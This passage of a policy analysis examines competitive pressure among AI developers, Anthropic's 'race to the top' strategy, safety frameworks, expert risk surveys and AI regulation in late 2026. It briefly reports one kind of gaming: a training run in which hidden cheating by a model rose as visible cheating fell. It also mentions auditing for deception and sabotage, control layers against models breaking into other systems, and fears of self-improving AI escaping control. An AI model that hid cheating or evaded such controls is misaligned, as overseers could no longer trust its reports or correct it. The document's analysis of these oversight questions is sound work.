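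If Cotra is right, the appendix on competitors already applies. But it would require Anthropic to delay only if the company were clearly ahead or had strong evidence that all the relevant rivals were careful. If a careless rival were close, Anthropic could continue even after crossing the threshold.

### What insiders and experts believe

People inside the companies describe pressure much like that in the models. The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that both companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. It warns that automated AI research could move beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks for technical and governance tools to pace automated AI development, not for an immediate pause.

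The list had 1,134 names when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on 28 July, and more people signed later. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

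The statement is unusually direct testimony because its signatories work for competing companies and many can observe the decisions they describe. It names no safeguard that a company dropped, so it is less useful as evidence about any particular one. People who are racing and want to continue may also have a motive to blame competition.

The companies disagreed about the petition. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it from their official accounts, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected that predictions of AI doom and centralised control were the greater danger, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Other critics suspected that leading companies were losing ground and wanted regulation to change the rules. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with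 the range of signatories, who included Meta's own chief scientist, though a company may endorse a petition for different reasons from the employees who sign it.

A wider group of specialists also takes the pressure seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts gave anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revised their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts considered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its severity averaged 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, level with the two highest-rated risks.

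The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards and then if they made practical, cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical efforts | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
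| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The large fall for competitive dynamics might mean the experts consider racing easier to reduce than the other dangers. Saeri and colleagues caution that their design can't establish this, partly because different experts may have imagined different policies. The study also set a lower bar for a catastrophe than the word suggests, counting any event that caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, more than a million deaths, or comparable damage to institutions. The 95% confidence interval around the 16.6% estimate runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, so the ranking of these risks is uncertain too.

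Competitive dynamics was less prominent when all the experts could name the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%, and competitive dynamics wasn't in the top five. The study carefully records what specialists expected at the end of 2025, but they were judging a future danger, so their ratings aren't observations of companies cutting back on safety.

### Why causation is hard to establish

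To say that a rival caused a change, one has to know what the company would have done without the rival. Most of the changes described above have another plausible explanation.

| Change | Evidence that rivals mattered | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause of April 2025 | Admitted, as a possible future reason | A wish for more freedom in general |
| Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause alone | Admitted | Difficulty in specifying or building safeguards for stronger models |
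| Shorter testing at OpenAI | Alleged by insiders | Faster automated tests |
| Late or missing safety reports in 2025 | Inferred | Company rules about which releases need one, or poor organisation |
| Redactions from METR's assessment | Admitted | Concern about speeding up the whole field |

Even an admission isn't conclusive, because a company that wants regulation or wants to excuse an unpopular decision has a reason to emphasise competition. A company accused of rushing has a reason to play it down. In its policy, Anthropic describes fixed lists of safeguards for future models as too rigid and says it can't yet specify in detail what will be needed, which gives some support to the alternative in the second row. The company might have wanted to loosen its promise even without competitors.

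Technical progress also makes it hard to tell whether competition has changed safety testing. When models improve quickly, rivals catch up sooner, and companies have more models to test and less time for each. Testing and competition would then change together even if neither influenced the other. The publicly known cases are also a poor sample, because journalists hear from employees who are unhappy about a rushed test but may never learn of a model that a company quietly delayed or decided not to build.

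A better study would compare launches by the same company. Suppose it tests models for eight weeks on average when no rival has released anything in the previous month, and for five weeks when one has. If the models are equally capable and the testing tools are the same, the three-week difference is a reasonable estimate of the effect of competition. If the five-week tests mostly came later, after automation had saved two weeks, competition could account for only one week of the difference. Researchers would need each test's start and end dates and a record of planned work that testers ran out of time to do.

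## Does a careful company at the front make its rivals more careful?

If rivals can lead a company to loosen its safeguards, they might also lead it to tighten them. Anthropic's founders built the company on this hope. They thought a developer that competed at the frontier and took more care than the others could reduce the risk from everyone's systems as well as its own. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", and says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The case for such a company rests on four mechanisms:

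- Rivals can copy the safety methods it publishes.
- Recruits and customers who prefer a careful company give its rivals a reason to match it.
- Its example and its public reports on risk can influence the law.
- If it gets ahead, it can spend its lead on safety work.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei acknowledges that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to make its rivals careful, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

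### How far safety frameworks have spread

Safety frameworks are a good test because their spread is easy to date. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined afterwards.

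By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of the other signatories, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had published nothing. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Going from one framework to twelve in 27 months is fast, but the contents varied:

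| What the framework contains | Number of the 12 frameworks |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Plans for oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability levels that call for more safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

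All twelve companies explained how they would update their framework, but only eight explained when they would stop developing a model.

Frameworks also did not spread to some important developers. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine leading companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which all release open-weight models, did not.

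### How much of the content spread

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising against such a demanding standard, but a company that copied the best existing version of every element would have scored 54%. Most companies had therefore left out a lot of good practice that rivals had published online.

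This is clearest in the elements where Anthropic was ahead. It scored 75% for having a senior officer responsible for risk, while three companies scored 25% for something similar and the typical score was zero. Anthropic also scored 75% for having an oversight body outside its board, where ten of the other eleven companies scored zero. It was also the only company to promise not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

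Anthropic hadn't adopted all of its rivals' practices either. OpenAI and the Korean company Naver each scored 90% for board oversight of risk, while Anthropic scored 25%.

These scores measure what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. The scoring also came before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone.

The Future of Life Institute's experts looked at practice too, including testing, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. If a careful leader were quickly pulling its rivals upward, their grades should have risen:

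| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

Of the seven rivals with two grades, one improved, four got worse and two stayed the same. But seven months is a short time, and the July edition added two measures, on serious incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades even if the companies' behaviour didn't change. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for stronger limits on AI, although it left the grading to outside experts.

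One of those experts thought that Anthropic's retreat from its pause promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If rivals can copy a leader's good practices, they can also copy its bad ones. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both added similar language within six months of Anthropic's footnote about careless rivals, but neither had created a risk officer role like Anthropic's by the time Stelling and colleagues scored them. The timing doesn't prove that they copied Anthropic, since any company might want a way out of its commitments.

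### Example or legal pressure?

Anthropic may have had little to do with even the part that did spread. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's mission and business, points out that shared regulatory pressure could also explain why rivals have similar frameworks. METR had the original idea, and governments collected companies' promises in Seoul. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. The European Union's code of practice also asks its signatories for one. All five companies with frameworks in the 2026 index had been updating them as American and European deadlines approached.

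A defender of the race to the top can reply that the law came later and built on what companies had already shown to be possible. A company has a much harder time convincing a legislature that a rule is unworkable when a competitor already follows it. On this account, Anthropic influenced its rivals partly through governments, so it matters less that they didn't copy it voluntarily.

Embedded evaluators may be a more recent example. In September 2026, Anthropic committed on its own to admit them, and a White House accord that month encouraged similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits the theory, but Amodei offers no evidence that one caused the other, and the accord is voluntary.

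Influence over the law can also work against safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a federal bill Anthropic had drafted was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei has since written that a federal bill should mostly set minimum requirements that states can add to, and Mowshowitz welcomed this.

### Do recruits reward a careful company?

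Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, so a practice that attracts researchers could spread even if no customer cares about it. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice.

This is plausible, but Amodei names no practice that spread this way and gives no numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that candidates know Anthropic looks for people who share its values. They may praise a practice to get the job and then cite it to the company they rejected as their reason, leading that company to overestimate how much recruits care about it. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway, but a rival that discovered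 the mistake might lose interest.

Whistleblower protection is a useful test of Amodei's claim about the power of recruits, because employees have a personal stake in it. If recruits had as much power as he suggests, this should have been one of the first areas where rivals matched Anthropic. But of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and the reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

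### Does the market already demand alignment?

Customers might push every developer towards alignment even without a careful leader. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has also rewarded companies for building better alignment tools. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published the piece.

Rinehart's main example is Petri, an automated auditor that Anthropic released for anyone to use. One AI model puts another through long, realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour, and a third model scores the results. Misalignment scores fell substantially over 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable. Rinehart names xAI as the exception.

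Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that nobody knows in advance what will make a technology safe, so society has to find out by trying things and correcting its mistakes. Wildavsky held that each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, stopping development would also stop the search for safety. The argument is strongest for failures that people can survive and learn from. Rinehart sees no guarantee that the trend will continue with much more capable models.

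The market explanation could account for the falling scores, but the race to the top could account for them equally well, because Anthropic published the tool. The scores may also have fallen partly because companies learned to do well on a particular kind of test. In the Google training run described earlier, visible signs of cheating fell while hidden cheating rose.

Buyers can also want things that harm them. A user may enjoy flattery and come back for more, but one reviewer for the index noted that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides linked to chatbots, arguably came from sycophantic models. Market demand probably explains much of the progress on reliability, but it gives companies far less reason to pay for precautions that protect people who aren't their customers.

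### Spending a lead on safety

The last mechanism works even if rivals copy nothing. A company that is ahead can pause, make its system safer and still finish first. This helps only if the company notices that its system has become dangerous, is willing to pause, and keeps its lead after its rivals respond.

Suppose the leading company will reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months and its nearest rival in 18, and that making such a system safe takes four months. The leader can stop at month 12, finish the safety work at month 16 and still be two months ahead.

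But the leader's success may attract more investment to its rival, whose researchers can also study the leader's products. If the rival works 20% faster from the start, it arrives after 18 ÷ 1.2 = 15 months. The lead is then only three months, and the leader must either skip a month of safety work or let the rival pass it. The last column below assumes the leader takes a month to notice the danger.

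| Rival's speed-up | Lead | Safety work that fits | If the leader notices a month late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | All 4 months | All 4 months |
| 10% | 4.4 months | All 4 months | 3.4 months |
| 20% | 3 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 50% | None | None | None |

A speed-up of just 12.5% uses up the whole margin, even if the leader notices at once.

Even in the first row, the rival has its own system at month 18. The leader's four months of work make that system safer only if the leader shares what it has learned and the rival uses it.

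It also matters how the leader got ahead. If it had moved at its rival's pace, nobody would have reached the dangerous level until month 18. It gained four months of safety work, but the danger arrived six months earlier. This might still be a good trade, since researchers can learn things from a dangerous system that they couldn't learn by guessing what it would be like. If the leader is ahead because its rivals slowed down, the danger doesn't arrive any sooner.

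Real leads may be much shorter than six months. In the critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 expects Anthropic to have a usable lead of less than a month when it matters. In the example, that would be enough time for less than a quarter of the work. The forecast is one person's judgment, but Anthropic and OpenAI did both reach similar levels of hacking ability in April 2026.

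The danger may also be hard to notice. Outside evaluators already think Anthropic may have crossed a threshold for automated research that the company said it had not reached. As for willingness, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe building AI safely was impossible. That is a high bar because a company could believe safe AI is possible in general and still be about to build a dangerous system.

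### The case against joining the race

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one to better safety practice. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the safety gains do not justify drawing rivals into the race to superintelligence. He also points to Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works to some extent from second place. If so, Anthropic could influence its rivals without advancing the frontier.

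In his essay, Amodei gives partial answers. He says a careful company influences its rivals less from second place, though neither he nor Mowshowitz can say how much less. He thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. He also asks for laws to slow the whole industry, so he isn't relying only on a careful company's example.

Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that care solves most of the problems with today's systems, but he expects much stronger ones to need more than that. If he is right, everyone would still be in danger even if every company were as careful as Anthropic. The index gives his view some support, since Anthropic's D+ was the highest grade any company received for managing the most extreme risks.

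Some of Anthropic's critics accept part of its case. CA23 calls the company's overall strategy deeply flawed, but says that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that its models are less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. CA23 also lists commercial success as very useful for influencing policy.

A new competitor can do harm even if its own models are safe, because the others may speed up to stay ahead of it. Formal models differ on how strong this effect is. Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, made a related complaint in an open letter on 1 December 2026. He thinks Anthropic's belief that only it will take the right precautions has sped up the race and made cooperation between companies harder. He left partly because he was no longer sure the world was better off with Anthropic in it, according to *Ex-Anthropic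 Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

### "If we don't, someone worse will"

A company can admit that it adds to the race and still argue that staying out would be worse, because others would build the technology anyway and take less care. This can be true, since a careful company does no good by leaving if a reckless one is certain to take its place.

Any company can claim to be the careful one, and companies founded partly over safety have added competitors to the race. Elon Musk has said he helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he thought Google took the dangers of AI too lightly. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, partly over safety. Musk started xAI in 2023, again with talk of building safer AI, and it now has a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute.

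If five companies each believe that they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five have the same reason to race. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race" (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). The argument is therefore only as strong as the independent evidence that a particular company is safer. Anthropic has some evidence because it came first in both gradings above, but it led OpenAI by one percentage point in one and a third of a letter grade in the other.

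Financial stakes make a company's own judgment less reliable. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a four-month pause reduced that value by 10%, shareholders would lose $150 billion. Evidence of danger is often ambiguous, and people who would lose a fortune by stopping may honestly find the reassuring interpretation more convincing.

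The day before the sale, critics published the MisAnthropic Statement, which more than 1,000 people have now signed, including Nobel laureates. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The best reply is probably that profit also pays for safety research and gives the company a voice in politics. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors weigh its mission against shareholders' profits, but they have yet to face a choice as expensive as the one in the example.

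### Compared with what?

Amodei claims that Anthropic's existence lowers the total risk. Testing this means comparing the real world with one without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. To illustrate what the answer depends on, suppose, with invented numbers, that four rivals each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careful company has a 2% chance.

| World | Total risk |
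|---|---|
| Four rivals, no careful company | 18.5% |
| Four rivals, and a fifth like them in the careful company's place | 22.6% |
| The careful company joins and the rivals don't change | 20.2% |
| It joins and each rival's risk falls to 4% | 16.8% |
| It joins and each rival's risk rises to 6% | 23.5% |

A careful company that takes the place of a fifth ordinary one reduces the total risk even if it influences nobody. If there would otherwise be only four companies, it has to reduce each rival's risk from 5% to about 4.5% to offset the risk it adds. A modest influence on rivals, for better or worse, is therefore enough to determine whether the careful company lowers or raises the total risk.

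Judging which row is closest to the truth requires knowing where Anthropic's researchers, investors and chips would have gone without it. They might have strengthened OpenAI and Google, or some of the researchers might have stayed out of frontier development. It also requires knowing how much later the most dangerous capabilities would have arrived, and whether METR and governments would have obtained safety frameworks from the other companies anyway.

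Researchers could still learn something from a smaller comparison between practices that Anthropic adopted first and similar ones that began elsewhere, such as the yearly external audits promised by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. If rivals copied 10 of 20 Anthropic practices within 18 months but only 4 of 20 from other companies, and no law required any of them, that would be good evidence that Anthropic's example matters. They would also have to check whether rivals moved up their releases or raised their spending after each major Anthropic model. Rivals' internal records would be the best source for both questions, because they would show whether a company changed its plans in response to Anthropic or had already decided to change them.

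## What rules could bind every developer in one country?

A government can require careless developers to take precautions they would not copy from a rival. It can also make carelessness less profitable. The main options change different parts of a developer's calculation:

| What the rule changes | Examples | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest standard of care | Tests, licences, audits | Tests miss the danger, or the law exempts the careless developer |
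| Speed | Waiting periods, limits on capability or computing | Developers advance in ways the rule doesn't measure |
| The cost of causing harm | Liability, compulsory insurance | No developer can pay for a catastrophe |
| The winner's prize | Windfall clause, taxes | Developers also race for power and fame |
| The cost of safety | Grants, discounted computing | The help frees money for faster development |

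### Testing and licensing

Tests and licences reduce risk most when they apply to the least careful developer. In the earlier example of five developers, a rule that halved the risk at the four careful ones but exempted the careless one would lower the total risk only from 18.3% to 16.7%. Reducing the careless developer's risk to 1% would lower the total to 4.9%.

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating AI much as the United States regulates aircraft, whose makers need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before a new design can carry passengers. Models above a computing threshold would have to undergo outside testing, and the government could block unsafe releases, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), a summary of his essay.

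Aviation also shows how approval can fail. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator might depend even more on the companies it oversees, because they employ many of the people who understand the newest models. It would also have a harder job than the FAA. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces in flight, but nobody has an equally reliable test of how an AI system will behave in situations its testers didn't imagine.

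### Making harm more expensive

Liability rules make developers pay for the damage they cause. That gives developers a reason to find out which precautions work, so the government doesn't need to know.

Liability works only for damage the developer can pay for. In the earlier example, racing earned a developer $10 billion and added 14 percentage points to the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Making it liable for the whole trillion would change nothing, because it could lose only the $50 billion it was worth. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the damage the developer couldn't pay for. If it had to insure against $200 billion of damage to other people, a fair premium for the extra risk would be 14% of that, or $28 billion, which is more than it earned by racing. But insurers would have to estimate a risk that nobody knows how to measure, and few would want to sell the policy.

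American nuclear operators share part of this burden. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, they must all contribute if an accident at any one reactor costs more than that reactor's own insurance covers. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safe the others are. AI developers mostly lack such a reason. The scheme can raise roughly $16 billion, which would cover a serious accident but not a catastrophe like the one in the example.

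The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed another remedy, in which courts award punitive damages for small accidents that could have been catastrophes. Suppose a careless release has a 10% chance of causing a small accident and a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected catastrophic damage is $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, a court would have to add $1 billion to the award for each small accident. It would also have to judge how close the accident came to being a catastrophe, and experts would probably disagree about that.

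Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz quotes and supports this position. Both think liability is necessary but can't ensure safety on its own.

### A smaller prize or cheaper safety

Developers would have less reason to race if winning were worth less. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which companies promise to give away a large part of any profits above an extremely high level, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Signing costs a company very little, because it will probably never earn that much.

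Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Each of three racing labs demands a safety benefit of about 8.3% before it accepts a month's delay. If the winner had to donate half of the prize, the required benefit would fall to about 5.8%. If the winner had to divide that half equally among all three labs, it would fall to 4.5%, because the losers would also receive something. The labs would still be much less willing to wait than under a common rule, where they would accept a month's delay for a benefit of 0.25%.

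A company that had just built the world's most powerful technology might also be hard to hold to an old promise. A tax would be easier to enforce, but only while the government was still stronger than the company.

Governments could instead make safety cheaper. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. Cheaper computing for everyone increased the risk if performance grew faster with spending than safety did. A large enough subsidy to one developer could make the risk very low, but helping a developer that was only somewhat more careful than its rivals often increased it. A government that wants to back the careful developer therefore has to identify it correctly and be prepared to subsidise it heavily.

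Grants specifically for safety might not increase total spending on safety. A developer that had planned to spend $100 million on safety could accept a $50 million grant, cut its own contribution to $50 million and spend the other $50 million on capabilities. Paying for safety methods that anyone can use would partly avoid this problem, because every developer that adopted them would benefit.

### The law in December 2026

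The European Union has the strongest binding rules. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if they are offered in the EU, even if their developers are based elsewhere. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and to have a dangerous model restricted or withdrawn.

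California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers have to publish information about each new model when they release it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblower protections. Those with revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

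None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires it to get permission before training a model. They can reveal that a company is careless and punish it for breaking its own published rules, but a company with weak rules may find them easy to follow.

The penalties also differ greatly in strength. In the earlier example, a new model brought in $3 billion a year after running costs, so California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about three hours of that income. The EU's maximum would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, close to the $351 million that a four-week delay cost in the example. The power to withdraw a model is probably a greater threat than the fine.

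### Small and open-weight developers

Legislators usually exempt small companies because compliance has fixed costs. Paperwork and audits that cost $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, and 20% at one with $100 million. But a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it had sold anything, and SB 53 would not require it to publish a safety framework.

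Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. A regulator can demand tests before a company publishes the weights, but it can't recall the copies afterwards. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does it may escape the rules altogether.

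Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, but thousands of universities and small businesses would then need lawyers to make harmless changes to a model. They could instead require the original developer to test how its model behaves after someone has tried to remove the safeguards. The test would catch the problem while the developer could still keep the weights private. It would not help with a model published abroad by a developer that ignores the rule.

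### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers the largest American developers but binds them only morally. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

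1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

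The design is sensible because each layer can catch failures in the one before it. But the accord creates no legal duties or penalties and, as Gan pointed out, sets no limit on speed. Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December, has not signed it.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. Legislators could use the accord as a draft without having to persuade the companies that outside audits are practical, but they could also use it as an excuse to do nothing.

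### Amodei's proposals

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei had published a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

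In November he drew five principles for legislation from the parts that one country could carry out. Parekh (2026) describes most of them in detail in *AI*, an industry newsletter.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block a release or a training run |
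| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check that safety practices work as the company describes |
| Speed limit | Companies wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency stops models that cross capability thresholds without matching safety and security |

Parekh thinks the powers to block training add up to "something close to a license to train". They would go much further than any law described above, because a model can do damage or be stolen before the company sells it. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure so that its decisions aren't arbitrary or secret.

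Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles voluntarily. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. It has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work. By then, Anthropic had also said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Outside evaluators had suspected this earlier.

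The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic wants every developer to wait that long, but on its own it waits at most a quarter as long. The race models predict this for a company whose rivals don't have to wait, though critics can still call it half-hearted.

In a related proposal on the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI capabilities, which companies would raise only after proving that their safeguards work. But Parekh notes that they did not say who would enforce the limits.

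### Congress

By June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a bill in the House. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One national rule is easier to follow than fifty state rules, but if it turned out to be weak, no state could strengthen it until the three years were over.

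Anthropic had its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would have overridden some state laws. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said the part about state law was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

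The court test is a serious weakness if the danger is hard to see. Evaluators might think a model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Most people would want to stop it, but a judge could reasonably find that no catastrophe was imminent. Amodei's November principles are stronger on this point because an agency could act when a model lacked the safeguards its abilities required. They would also leave states mostly free to go further.

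Any bill the current Congress leaves unfinished will lapse in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, but it will still need the signature of President Trump, who has said that AI firms should police themselves.

### Can embedded evaluators be independent?

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks industry self-regulation would fail even if the people in charge meant well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he grants that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them when they became inconvenient.

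Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and evaluators who earned a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk would be tempted to apply for those jobs. He expects a relationship closer to that of the energy company Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts for a client that paid it well.

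Anthropic's record gives Karpf some support. When METR assessed Anthropic's pace that autumn, the company removed much of the most informative evidence from the public version of the assessment and dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power. An evaluator with legal powers could have insisted on publishing the evidence and carrying out the check.

The November principles answer part of this criticism, since they would give evaluators legal backing. A levy on all frontier developers could pay the evaluators' salaries, and a ban on joining a company they had recently evaluated would reduce the temptation to please it. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, which would make it harder for the company to rely on one friendly reviewer.

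Legal backing may still not be enough, because evaluators who see a danger also need someone willing to act on their report. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Fed concluded in its own review that they hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them.

### Why training computing is a poor speedometer

A limit on AI development needs something to measure. The obvious candidate is the amount of computing used to train a model, which both the EU and California use in their thresholds. It's easy to count, and developers can estimate it before training begins.

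The compute threshold is becoming less useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. As written, California's SB 53 doesn't count a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, so it may not cover some of the most capable systems in the world.

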